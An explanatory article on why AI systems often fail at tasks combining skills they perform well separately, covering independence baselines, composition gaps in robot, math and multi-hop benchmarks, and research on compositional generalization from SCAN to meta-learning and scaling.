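# Is Combining Many Skills Harder for AI Than Mastering Each One Alone?

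## What does it mean for combining skills to be harder?

Composition means using several skills together to complete one task. A component skill is an ability that researchers can test alone, such as adding two numbers or moving one object to a given place. A system succeeds at a composite task only if all the component skills it requires work. AI systems often score well on the component skills and much worse on the composite task. Researchers have found this pattern in language models, software agents and robots.

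Moving objects around a table with a robot arm is a simple example of the pattern. *LADDER* (2026), a benchmark that runs mostly in simulation, builds longer tasks out of shorter ones. One task is to move a carrot onto a plate, and a longer one adds moving a spoon there as well. Each required placement counts as one subgoal. The robot was controlled by a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. It completed 85.4% of tasks with one subgoal and 26.9% of tasks with two. The objects stayed the same size in the longer tasks, and scripted programs had already completed every task, so the longer tasks were physically possible.

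### Two meanings of "harder"

Calling the two-object task harder could simply mean that the robot succeeds at it less often than at either object alone. This is true of nearly all composite tasks, because a task that requires every part to succeed cannot succeed more often than its least reliable part. Exceptions come from differences in testing, such as allowing retries on the composite task but not on the parts.

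A stronger claim is that the robot succeeds less often than its record on single objects would predict. If it handles the carrot 90% of the time and the spoon 90% of the time, and the two kinds of failure are independent, it should manage both in 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of attempts. This product is the independence baseline. If the measured rate is 0.81, combining the skills adds no difficulty beyond the extra chance to fail. If the measured rate is 0.5, there is a composition gap of 0.31, and multiplication explains only 0.09 of the 0.40 drop from 0.9.

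For the robot in *LADDER*, the baseline is 0.854 × 0.854, or about 0.73, and the gap is about 0.46. This gap is a rough estimate because some two-subgoal tasks require things that no one-subgoal task does, such as moving the carrot to the plate and then to a towel.

The same calculation works for large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn to predict what comes next from huge amounts of text and are then trained further to follow instructions. In *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) joined pairs of grade-school math problems so that the answer to the first became a number in the second. In one pair, the number of female unicorns in the Scottish Highlands becomes the size of Peter's locker. If a model's accuracy is S₁ on the first problems and S₂ on the second problems, its expected accuracy on the pairs is S₁ × S₂. Their "reasoning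 gap" is the measured accuracy minus this product, so a shortfall is negative.

Other published gaps are measured differently. *AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares accuracy on a combined question with the share of items where the model gets both parts right separately. *CDR-Bench* (2026), which tests how faithfully models follow data-cleaning recipes, reports an average score of 58.8% on single operations and 30.8% on the composed task, a gap of 28 points. Multiplying the rates for two skills at 58.8% each gives a baseline of about 35%, which could account for most of a gap like that.

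### When failures are linked

Real failures are rarely independent, so the combined success rate can differ from the baseline even if neither skill gets worse. Suppose two skills each fail on 10 of 100 tasks. The system completes 90 tasks if both skills fail on the same 10, and 80 if they fail on different ones. Its success rate can therefore be anywhere from 0.8 to 0.9, while the baseline is 0.81. A rate of 0.5 would mean that at least one skill worked less well in the joined task than it did alone. The same reasoning gives a minimum of about 0.71 for the carrot and the spoon, but the robot managed only 0.27.

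The range of possible joint success rates widens as the skills get weaker. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) uses a coin flip to show how wide it can get. Each of two steps succeeds half the time, so multiplying their success rates gives one quarter. But if one step succeeds only on heads and the other only on tails, they never both succeed, and if both succeed only on heads, they both succeed half the time.

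According to *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a pilot study of language models working out value-added tax, results should rise above the baseline when errors cluster on the same hard cases and fall below it when passing work from one step to the next creates new errors. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), results were far above the baseline. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed single segments of a software workflow 94.9% of the time, which predicts about 35% for 20 segments in a row, but its actual rate was 72.7%. This was partly because a model that handled the early segments of a workflow usually handled the later ones too, and partly because the grading did not require a chained run to pass every intermediate check again. An agent may also recover from an early error and succeed, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes.

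The predicted success rate for a combined task depends on which rates are multiplied. Suppose the first step succeeds 90% of the time, and the second succeeds 90% of the time after a successful first step but always fails after a failed one. The chance that both steps succeed is then 81%, which matches the product of the rates from separate tests (0.9 × 0.9). Within the combined task, the second step's overall success rate is only 81%, so multiplying the rates measured there gives 73% (0.9 × 0.81), which is too low. Dependence between steps therefore does not by itself make the combined success rate differ from the product of the separately tested rates.

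### Four ways a gap can open

The system may fail to work out which skill the task needs. *ManiUnit* (Wei, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot making microwave popcorn. The robot faces a closed microwave door both before the bag goes in, when it should open the door, and afterward, when it should press the start button. The camera image and the instruction are much the same both times. Language models can have a similar problem with text. One question from Alazraki and colleagues lists 1 power drill, 6 hammers, 3 extension cords, 1 leaf blower and 7 screwdrivers, and asks how many items go into a cabinet for electrical tools. The addition is easy, but the model has to notice that it must first judge which items are electrical. The researchers found that the joined questions tended to activate the models' neurons for math and not those for common sense.

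Skills can also interfere when both are active at once. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) isolates this effect using small blocks of learned input, each of which makes a language model perform one operation without changing the model's parameters. One block shifts a string of digits to the left, turning 26647378 into 66473782. Another swaps neighboring digits, turning that result into 66747328. With both blocks in a single prompt, no model tested averaged above 7.6% accuracy on combinations. When the two operations ran separately, with the output of one fed into the other, accuracy was between 88.2% and 100%. The study counts a pair of digit skills as interfering when its accuracy falls significantly below the product of the two separate accuracies, and every pair met that test. The experiments show that severe interference can happen, but they used purpose-built skills on small models,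 so they don't show how common it is in ordinary use.

A skill may succeed and still leave a bad state for the next one. The handoff is the point where one skill ends and the next has to start from the state it left. *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (Rui, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that drives toward an object and stops where its camera can see the object but its arm cannot reach it. An ordinary check would count the drive as a success, but the grasp that follows is unlikely to work. Opening a door can cause a similar problem if it moves the next target out of view.

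Finally, the joined task may call for an ability that none of its parts needs, such as planning, memory or keeping track of progress. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models lists to edit. Inserting 4 at position 2 of [1, 2, 3] takes one operation. If the model must then delete position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, it has to keep track of the changed list, since each instruction refers to the latest version. The paper separates three extra demands: staying correct over many steps, switching between kinds of operation, and combining results from separate branches of the work. Models trained only on single operations were almost perfect at those operations, but their accuracy on branching problems fell to nearly zero as the problems grew. Many language models now reason step by step, writing out intermediate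 results before the final answer. These written steps act as working memory, because the model can read them back.

These causes can overlap. A half-finished calculation in a model's own text can be both a distraction and a bad starting state. Researchers therefore remove one possible cause at a time and see whether the gap closes.

### How experiments tell the causes apart

The simplest control is to test the parts on the same items as the whole. Alazraki and colleagues wrote two sub-questions for every joined question. For the tool cabinet, one asks which tools are electrical, and the other names the electrical tools and asks only for the total. If a model passes both and fails the joined version, it can do each part of that item, so clustering on hard cases cannot explain the failure. The researchers also gave the questions to non-experts, who got both parts right on 78.9% of items and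 the joined question right on 82.8%. That is above the baseline of about 75% from multiplying their separate scores, so confusing wording is unlikely to be what lowers the models' scores.

Giving a model a correct plan tests whether planning is the problem. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, had a strong model write a roadmap of intermediate goals for each of 354 math problems. The tested model then tried each problem with no help, with the roadmap, and with the roadmap plus the intermediate answers. It also tried each step alone. If a model can do every step alone and solves the problem once it has the roadmap, it lacked a plan. If it also needs the intermediate answers, it had trouble carrying out the steps within the full problem. If it can do every step alone but fails even with both kinds of help, combining the steps is the likely difficulty. In one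 case, an 8-billion-parameter model solved both steps in all eight tries but failed the full problem all eight times, even when given both answers. A different model solved it six times out of eight with the same help.

That last category also includes failures unrelated to combining skills. Another language model reviewed the cases and attributed 22% to 29% of each model's to grading or formatting errors, and some of the roadmaps left out a necessary step.

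*LADDER* includes a robot version of this control. An orchestrator, a program that splits the task into subgoals and checks each result, gives the controller one instruction at a time. Success on two-subgoal tasks rises from 26.9% to 58.4%. The same setup completes 80.2% of single placements, which gives a baseline of about 64% for two placements, so most of the gap between the success rate and the baseline is gone. The orchestrator also retries failed placements, so the improvement is not due to splitting the task alone.

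*STaD* (An, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026) adds the results of a problem's solution steps to the prompt one at a time, starting with the first. In one example, a model has to work out a woman's daily earnings from selling eggs. It fails the original problem, and fails again when the prompt states how many eggs she uses. It succeeds once the prompt also states how many are left to sell. The model fails at the subtraction when it has to combine it with the multiplication that follows.

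Handoffs need a different method, which is to restore a correct intermediate state. In a simulator, Wei and colleagues replay a recorded demonstration up to the moment before a given skill, then let the robot's model take over. This lets them test later skills even when the model would have failed an earlier one. They can also alter the starting state on purpose. Changing the position of some arm or torso joints, while keeping the object and instruction the same, cut success by about 56% relative to the original starts. Rui and colleagues compare starting states more directly by running the same trained skills from clean snapshots and from the states that earlier skills actually left.

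The last measurement requires no intervention, only a record of each step. For two skills, joint success exactly equals the success rate of the first multiplied by the success rate of the second *given that the first succeeded*. Suppose the measured joint rate is again 0.5 and the first skill worked in 0.85 of the joined attempts. The second then worked in 0.5 / 0.85, or about 0.59, of the attempts that reached it, compared with 0.9 alone, so most of the loss occurs after the handoff. Selection would tend to hide this kind of drop, because attempts that pass the first step tend to be easier, and the second skill's success rate on them should, if anything, be higher than its rate alone. Hosseini and colleagues used this measure and found that some models often failed the follow-up problem even after solving the one before it. Some also did worse on the opening problem because another question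 followed it, which is a mild form of interference.

### When the parts had an easier test

All of these comparisons require scoring each skill under the same conditions as the combined task. Suppose a robot successfully handles each of two objects 90% of the time on a tidy bench, but only 75% of the time on the crowded table where it has to handle both. The baseline for the crowded table is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56, so a measured success rate of 0.5 leaves a gap of 0.06. Using the tidy-bench scores would raise the baseline to 0.81 and the gap to 0.31.

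Scoring rules may also explain some of the difference between Rui and colleagues' scores for separate skills and whole tasks. They had a vision-language model, which reads both text and images, judge the separate skills, with people reviewing its decisions. For whole tasks, they used the simulator's formal conditions. One run completed the whole sequence for turning on a radio, but the simulator did not register the radio as on.

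If the first skill crowded the table, the resulting loss counts as a difficulty of combining skills. But if the crowded table would have been just as hard for a single skill, the extra gap comes from the tests. Running the second skill alone on the table, once as it was before the first skill acted and once as the first skill left it, would distinguish these cases.

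## Can neural networks recombine what they have learned?

The comparisons so far assume, perhaps wrongly, that a system has learned each component skill in a form it can reuse. A network could respond correctly to "walk twice" because it learned what "twice" does to any verb, or only because "walk twice" came up often in training. Tests of compositional generalization separate these possibilities by training a network on some combinations of familiar elements and scoring it on combinations left out of training. The debate behind these tests began with an argument about human minds.

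### The argument from systematicity

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn attacked connectionism, the view that networks of simple connected units can explain human thought. (Today's neural networks descend from those networks.) Their main argument was that thought is systematic, meaning that the ability to think one thing comes with the ability to think related things. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, give the example of "Ann introduced Bill to Claire." Anyone who understands that sentence also understands "Bill introduced Claire to Ann."

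This is easy to explain in a symbolic system, which builds complex thoughts out of separate parts. The system represents the sentence as a relation with three slots, such as introduced(Ann, Bill, Claire). If it can fill the slots in one order, it can fill them in another, unless its designer adds a rule to prevent that. A neural network represents the sentence as a pattern of activity across many units. That pattern may not contain separate pieces for Ann, Bill and introducing, so the network may not be able to represent the reversed sentence.

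Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could behave systematically by implementing a symbolic system, as Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*. They objected that connectionism did not explain why all human minds are systematic. Goodale and Mascarenhas illustrate this objection with a language of four sentences, made from two names and one verb. A lookup table listing all four would behave perfectly, but it would not explain why every speaker has all four and never just three. Even Paul Smolensky, one of their chief opponents, agreed that symbolic systems are systematic almost automatically, while making a network systematic takes ingenuity.

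Experiments can answer a narrower question about what AI systems can do, which is whether a network with ordinary training handles new combinations correctly.

### SCAN and its successors

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time and were then the leading approach to machine translation. Their dataset, SCAN, has 20,910 commands built from 13 words, and each command has one correct sequence of actions. For "jump opposite left and walk thrice," the correct output is LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK, which means turning left twice to face the other way, jumping, and then walking three times.

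They left out different commands in different experiments. The scores below are the best that any of their network designs achieved.

| Commands left out of training | Accuracy on them |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| All commands that need 24 to 48 actions (the longest in training needed 22) | 20.8% |
| All longer commands that use "turn left" (training had it only on its own) | 90.3% |
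| All longer commands that use "jump" (training had it only on its own) | 1.2% |

On the random split, the networks could recombine a good deal. One scored about 93% on new commands after training on only 4% of all commands. The networks could also recombine "turn left," but they largely failed with "jump." LTURN also appears in the correct outputs for commands such as "walk left," so the networks saw many examples of a left turn inside a longer sequence. They saw JUMP only as the answer to the single word "jump." The best networks got at least 95% of their training commands right, so the independence baseline for "jump twice" is roughly 0.9, and nearly all of the shortfall is a composition gap.

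Lake and Baroni then added a few combined "jump" commands to the training data. Accuracy on the remaining combinations was 38.3% with 8 of these commands, 77.8% with 16, and 88.4% with 32. A system that had learned a rule for "twice" would not need dozens of examples with each new verb. Such a system would also be unlikely to make some of the errors they found. For example, a network that passed the "turn left" test got "jump right and turn left twice" right but "jump right and turn left" wrong.

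Lake and Baroni themselves wondered whether the "jump" experiment gave the network too little evidence that "jump" is the same kind of word as "walk." Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) argued in *Jump to better conclusions* that SCAN does not always measure the kind of generalization it was designed for. When they reversed the task, so that a network had to recover the command from the actions, models that did well in one direction did not necessarily do well in the other.

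Later datasets were closer to real language. In COGS (2020), a model must translate an English sentence into its logical form. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) quotes the example "A hedgehog ate the cake," whose logical form identifies an eating event, the hedgehog as the eater and the cake as the thing eaten. In CFQ, from about the same time, a model must write database queries that answer questions. CFQ's designers split the data so that the individual parts are about equally common in training and testing, but the combinations differ as much as possible, as *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) explains.

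These tests also exposed weaknesses in the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models. According to *CompoST* (2025), transformers did well on CFQ when the test combinations resembled the training ones, but their accuracy dropped sharply when the combinations differed. In *-CFQ* (2020), accuracy kept improving as the training set grew, but new combinations remained difficult at every size. Other researchers reached near-perfect scores on SCAN and COGS, but *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality ?* (2025) objects that their methods need either extra training examples or drastic changes to the network that nobody has shown to work beyond these benchmarks.

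### Training networks to recombine

If ordinary training does not reliably produce this ability, researchers can try to train it directly. Lake and Baroni (2023) introduced a method for doing so, meta-learning for compositionality (MLC), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. They trained a small transformer on 100,000 short problems, each with its own invented language. In each problem, the network receives example phrases with their translations into colored circles and must translate new phrases.

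In one such language, "dax" means a red circle and "lug" means a blue one. "Fep" repeats the word before it three times, so "dax fep" is red, red, red. "Kiki" swaps what is on either side of it, so "dax kiki lug" is blue, red. The meanings change from problem to problem, so memorizing them doesn't help, but the ability to work them out from a few examples and recombine them carries over.

Lake and Baroni gave 25 people the same kind of task. People produced exactly the right sequence 80.7% of the time, and the network did so 82.4% of the time. When the answer was longer than any sequence in the examples, people were right 72.5% of the time and the network 77.8%. The network also made humanlike mistakes, which is less surprising given that its training answers included such mistakes at about the rate people made them.

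A variant of MLC cut the transformer's error rate on SCAN's "jump" problem from 99.27% with ordinary training to 0.22%. On the COGS tests of new words and word combinations, its error rate was 0.87%. It still failed every item on SCAN's longer sequences and on three kinds of new sentence structure in COGS. Lake and Baroni concluded that the method works when a new problem resembles the training problems, even if the particular phrases are new.

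Critics think even this is too generous. Woydt and colleagues found that 179 of the 200 validation problems used combinations of rules that had already appeared in training, once they ignored which words and colors stood for what. A good score on those problems could therefore come partly from memory.

Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the most systematic version of the network on 100 random phrases from the language Lake and Baroni had used with people. It got 51 of them right however the researchers assigned words and colors, and it never got 25 of them right. For one type of phrase, accuracy was 62% when the new color was green and 16% when it was yellow, although the choice of color should make no difference. The network had trained on rules that produce 2 to 8 circles, and it could not learn to repeat something nine times or to copy it once. When the researchers retrained it without rules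 that produce four circles, it could not reliably apply those either.

These failures weaken the claim that the network learned a general rule for combining things. Nobody has tested people on the same phrases, so the failures don't show that people would do better, though Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would succeed. They also object that matching human behavior would not answer Fodor and Pylyshyn, who wanted an explanation of systematicity. That objection doesn't change the practical result that changing the training took the same kind of network from failing almost every "jump" command to failing almost none.

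### More data or more combinations?

Most AI developers do not train on invented languages. They train larger models on more data, so it matters whether that alone improves recombination.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, tested this with images, controlling exactly which combinations appeared in training. Each property can take n values, and each value appears in k of the training combinations. With four colors and four shapes, n is 4 and there are 16 possible combinations. If k is 2, each color appears with two shapes and each shape in two colors, which gives eight training combinations. The network must then name both the color and the shape in images of the other eight.

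With three values per property and k = 2, the networks scored close to 100% on the combinations in their training data. On the other combinations, accuracy fell by 27% to 95% for all but one property in each dataset, and by 3% to 17% for that one. The researchers chose the best version of each network by its test score, which favored the networks.

The researchers then gave the networks four times as many images of the same combinations. When each color came with only one shape (k = 1), accuracy on new combinations still dropped by 60% to 80%. A network trained on such images can identify the shape from the color alone, and more images of the same combinations don't change that.

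Adding combinations did help. Accuracy on unseen combinations was 60% to 80% when training covered a quarter to three-quarters of all combinations, and it passed 90% on most datasets when training covered more. The networks with the widest coverage also represented an image roughly as a sum of one part for the color and another for the shape. Uselis and colleagues proved that if a network's representation has exactly this form, two combinations per value are enough to get all the others right. But the networks approached this form only after training on most of the combinations.

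Image generators show the same pattern. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, trained image generators from scratch on simple shapes. Generators that saw many combinations a few times each did better than those that saw a few combinations many times. When asked for one property outside the training range, such as an unusually large size, and ordinary values for the rest, the generators mostly got the ordinary properties right, as they would if skills failed independently. Position was the exception, because an unfamiliar position could also make an object's size, rotation and shape wrong.

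Training data can cover a set of skills well without including every combination of them. *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) describes a set of 64 robot tasks, each made up of several smaller instructions. Training on a quarter of the tasks, chosen so that every pair of instructions appeared together in at least one, gave 78.2% success on the tasks left out. Training on all 64 gave 78.6%. Small training sets that included each instruction at least once, but not every pair, did poorly.

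### The case for scale

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*. Each of their tasks is a mathematical function that combines a few modules from a larger pool. A plain neural network must predict the function's output from an input and a description of the task. As the researchers increased the number of training tasks and the size of the network, its predictions became nearly perfect on combinations they had left out of training. The number of training tasks it needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks.

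They offer a mathematical reason why this could happen. A network that memorizes every combination must grow exponentially with the number of modules in each task. They proved that a network can instead approximate all the tasks by reusing the modules, with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the size of the pool. Reuse therefore becomes the simpler solution as the pool grows. They proved that such a network exists, but not that training will find it.

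The result holds only if every module appears in training and the modules are linked, meaning that no group of them appears only with its own members. Performance fell noticeably when a few modules were rare. *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy* (2025) similarly reports that, for SCAN-like commands, spreading the training data more evenly could make up for covering fewer cases.

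Much of the disagreement with Uselis and colleagues comes from what each group means by "data." Redhardt and colleagues increased the number of different combinations, which also helped in the image experiments, while Uselis and colleagues found little benefit from more examples of the same combinations. Redhardt and colleagues first posted their paper under the firmer title *Scale leads to compositional generalization*, and the later title fits their conditions better.

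The effect of model size is less settled. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes an older study of language models in which additional training on the task gave larger models no advantage, or even a disadvantage. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) reports a modest benefit from size in Qwen3 language models that were trained on worked examples of two-step combinations and given 64 tries at each new problem. With 100 examples, a model with 4 billion parameters solved 17.0% of the problems and one with 32 billion solved 25.4%. Going from 100 to 250 examples raised an 8-billion-parameter model from 18.3% to 33.6%, a bigger gain than the eightfold increase in size produced.

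Some positive results may not involve recombination. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences of simple operations on strings of letters. One operation sorts the letters, and another returns the most common one. Applying these two in either order gives the same answer, because sorting a single letter leaves it unchanged, so a network trained on one order can get the other right without combining anything new.

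When the researchers removed all such overlaps between training and test, accuracy fell to near zero for networks trained only on final answers. Redhardt and colleagues' positive result avoids this weakness because their definition requires different combinations to compute different functions.

Pruthi and colleagues also varied how often each operation appeared in particular positions and next to particular neighbors. The more the test differed from training in this respect, the worse the networks did, even those that had learned to write out the intermediate results.

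### What carries over to large models

The researchers in these experiments know everything their networks trained on, so they can tell whether a combination is new. The training data of large language models are mostly secret and too big to check by hand, so a combination that a test treats as new may have appeared in the training data. Pruthi and colleagues demonstrated this problem with Llama 3-8B, a language model from Meta. After they gave it additional training that included programs equivalent to those in a coding test, it became significantly more accurate at predicting the test programs' outputs.

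Direct tests of large pretrained models have mostly found partial success. GPT-4, a leading model in 2023, scored 58% on Lake and Baroni's invented-language task, but this is weak evidence about models three years newer. Uselis and colleagues tested CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions, and Meta's DINO models, which learned from images alone. All did better on new combinations than a network trained from scratch. CLIP was best at colors and the newer DINO model at shapes. The best model on each dataset scored above 90% on some properties after seeing only two combinations per value, but no model was close to perfect on everything.

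The experiments show that an ordinary neural network, with no symbolic machinery added, can learn to handle combinations it has never seen. They also suggest that a large model is likely to be weak on combinations that are rare in its training data. Many combinations are rare even in enormous datasets. Uselis and colleagues found that most possible adjective-noun pairs never occur in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images. Ordinary-sounding pairs such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple" are rare or missing.

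SCAN and similar benchmarks also leave out much of what makes it difficult to combine skills in practice. A SCAN command names every operation and how the operations fit together, so the network never has to decide which skill to use. A model could score perfectly on SCAN and still fail a question like the one about the tool cabinet.

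## Do language models fail when two steps they can do are joined?

Researchers cannot keep chosen combinations out of a large language model's training data, as they could with SCAN. Instead, they ask the model to do each step separately and then ask a question that needs both.

Answering "When did the person who gave the 'I have a dream' speech die?" takes two facts: Martin Luther King Jr. gave the speech, and he died on April 4, 1968. In *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2022), Ofir Press and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models on two-fact questions like this one. The models repeatedly failed questions even when they could answer each part separately. Press and colleagues called this the compositionality gap.

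The compositionality gap differs from a gap measured against the independence baseline because it compares a model's performance on the parts and the whole of the same question. Researchers report it in two ways. Suppose a model gets both parts right for 90 of 100 questions, and the joined version right for 60 of those 90 and none of the other 10. Alazraki and colleagues would subtract 60% from 90% and report a gap of 30 points. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, would report 33%, the share of the 90 that the model failed when the parts were joined.

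### Answering at once

Khandelwal and Pavlick tested models that had to answer without writing out any steps. One of their 18 tasks was to give the birth year of a book's author. The prompt lists ten titles paired with years, then a new title such as *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas*, and the model must reply 1971, the year its author, John Boyne, was born. If f maps a book to its author and g maps an author to a birth year, the task is to compute g(f(x)) for a book x.

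Llama 3 3B, a small model from Meta, failed between 20% and 100% of the joined questions whose steps it could do, depending on the task. On four of the tasks, this failure rate fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, to 39% for the largest, with 405 billion, but it did not improve between 70 billion and 405 billion. Some of these failures may have nothing to do with joining the steps, because the model has to infer the rule from examples that never state it.

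A transformer passes its input through a fixed stack of layers. To answer at once when a book's author was born, it has to identify the author early enough to leave layers for looking up the birth year. Biran and colleagues (2024) found in *Hopping Too Late* that models resolve the two facts in different layers, and proposed repairing failures by copying a later layer's result back into an earlier one.

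Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for the intermediate result with the logit lens, which translates a layer's internal state into the words it most resembles. When Llama 3 3B gives the Spanish for a word's opposite, as in "bogus" to "auténtico," the English opposite ("authentic") tends to appear first, in the middle layers. When it gives the birth year of a film's director, as in *Cape Fear* to 1942, the logit lens doesn't detect the director's name.

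A model can reach the right answer with or without the intermediate step, and which route it took was only weakly related to its accuracy. The route depended more on how the model represents the inputs and answers. If roughly the same shift leads from every input to its answer, the model tends to skip the intermediate step. A correct answer to a joined question is therefore weak evidence that the model joined the two steps. The logit lens can miss an intermediate step, so finding no trace of one does not prove that the model skipped it, though an experiment that altered the model's internal states supported the logit lens results.

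Models probably learn a direct route to the answer in training. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) tests questions such as "What is the birthday of X's friend?" about a set of 100,000 people. For a held-out group, models answered the single questions with up to 97% accuracy. But in most versions of the experiment, a model that could name the friend and give the friend's birthday still rarely answered the joined question correctly.

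### Writing out the intermediate result

If a model first writes "The person who gave the speech is Martin Luther King Jr.," the name becomes part of its input. The second lookup can then start at the model's first layer, as if someone had asked about King directly. Press and colleagues used this idea in self-ask, a method in which the model writes and answers follow-up questions before answering the original one. Self-ask substantially reduced the gap.

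With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, language models now answer two-fact questions about as often as they answer both parts separately. Alazraki and colleagues had 16 open models, whose parameters anyone can download, write out their reasoning on Bamboogle, a set of 125 such questions from Press and colleagues. On average, the models got both parts right for 53% of the questions and the joined version right for 52%. In more than 80% of the failures on the joined version, the model had also failed at least one of the parts.

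A model that gets a part right once may have been lucky, however. *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) therefore checked that models recalled each fact consistently before testing the combination. The researchers asked for every fact in several wordings, asked each sub-question alone, and kept only the questions whose parts passed both checks. The questions concern dates, and one asks the model to put four events in order: the discovery of penicillin, the moon landing, the invention of the telephone and the end of World War I.

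The stability check removed 15% to 44% of the questions that would have passed the usual test. It lowered the failure rate by only 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points, so unstable knowledge explains a small part of the gap.

Three small models had nearly equal stability, between 87.7% and 89.9%, but they differed greatly in ordering two events, even though the events were more than 50 years apart. Qwen3-8B failed none of its 17 questions, Qwen2.5-7B failed 3 of 25, and DeepHermes, which had learned to imitate written reasoning, failed 9 of 19. The samples are small, but the difference between 0 of 17 and 9 of 19 is unlikely to be due to chance.

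With six facts, every model that had enough stable facts to test failed at least two-thirds of the time when limited to four sentences of reasoning. Yu and colleagues then turned on Qwen3's thinking mode, which allows thousands of words, and the model solved 23 of 32 questions it had failed. Its failure rate had climbed steeply as the number of facts grew, but with thinking on it stayed between about 19% and 29%. Failures dropped to 4% on ranking questions, but the model still failed 53% of questions about which events came after a given one.

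Some of those failures have causes other than joining facts. Ranking eight events also requires sorting, and neither check tests whether a model can sort eight dates. Yu and colleagues reviewed 251 failures and attributed 28% of them to scoring or formatting.

### One calculation feeding another

The model also writes out its work in Compositional GSM, a set of paired math problems from Hosseini and colleagues in which the second problem uses the answer to the first. In one pair, the first problem is to find how many female unicorns live in the Scottish Highlands, given that a third of the world's 27 unicorns live there and two-thirds of those are female. The answer, 6, is the size of Peter's locker in cubic inches in the second problem. His locker is a quarter the size of Zack's, which is half the size of Timothy's, so Timothy's is 48 cubic inches.

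By 2024 the strongest models lost very little on such pairs. GPT-4o scored 1.1 points below the independence baseline, while the cheaper GPT-4o mini, which nearly matched it on single problems, scored 14.2 points below. Llama 3 70B scored 4.9 points below the baseline, and the 8-billion-parameter version scored 27.5 points below. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered more than 80% of questions correctly on a test of high-school competition math, but fewer than 60% of these pairs.

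Hosseini and colleagues checked whether the models had memorized the original problems, which are public. Most models did about as well when a number in a problem was changed, so memorization is unlikely to explain the gap. Small models improved a lot when they wrote a program instead of prose. Llama 3 8B solved 69% more pairs this way, while Llama 3 70B solved only 2% more. The program computes the first answer and passes it to the second problem, so the model can't slip on the arithmetic or lose track of the number.

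### Steps of different kinds

Bamboogle joins two facts, and Compositional GSM joins two calculations. AgentCoMa, the source of the tool-cabinet question, joins a common-sense choice to one arithmetic operation. It has 260 questions about housework, shopping, lab work, personal assistance and travel. People wrote all of them after GPT-4o failed to produce usable ones.

Alazraki and colleagues tested 61 open models, with 1.5 billion to 141 billion parameters, on questions that join two steps. The models' median accuracy was above 85% on each step alone and nearly 75% for getting both steps right when asked separately, but 42% on the joined questions. The 16 models they examined most closely averaged 80% for getting both steps right separately and 51% on the joined questions, a gap of 29 points. People showed no such gap.

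One question in the set concerns a fitness app that awards a "social" medal for every sports event with at least 20 active athletes. A user has jogged alone every day for a week, played two semi-professional soccer matches and four basketball games, and run the London Marathon once. A soccer match has 22 players on the field and a basketball game only 10, so the user has earned three medals, two for soccer and one for the marathon.

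Llama 3.3 70B, which had the highest joined score of the 61 models, got both parts of this question right. It chose soccer and the marathon when asked only which events qualify, and it counted 3 medals when told how many athletes each event has. On the joined question, it answered 7. It wrote that basketball has two teams of five but still gave the user four medals for basketball, citing "multiple matches per session."

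The same models do not show this gap on joined questions whose steps are of the same kind. In each cell below, the first number is the share of questions for which the model answered both parts correctly on their own, and the second is its accuracy on the joined questions. MultiArith is a set of simple two-step arithmetic problems.

| Model | Two facts (Bamboogle) | Two calculations (MultiArith) | Common sense, then arithmetic (AgentCoMa) |
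|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.2%, 55.2% | 97.8%, 99.4% | 68.3%, 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 53.6%, 53.6% | 98.9%, 100% | 90.0%, 60.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67.2%, 71.2% | 98.9%, 100% | 90.0%, 73.3% |

The smallest loss on AgentCoMa was 12.8 points, by a model with 2.4 billion parameters, but that model got both parts right on only 36.1% of the questions, so its score had less room to fall. As a share of the starting level, Llama 3.3 70B and a 70-billion-parameter model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 lost least, at just under a fifth each. OLMo 2 32B lost the most points, falling from 77.2% on the separate parts to 36.1% when they were joined. For Llama 3.3 70B, the strongest model, the way the baseline is calculated hardly matters. Multiplying its scores on the two parts gives 90.2%, and it got both parts right on 90.0% of the questions.

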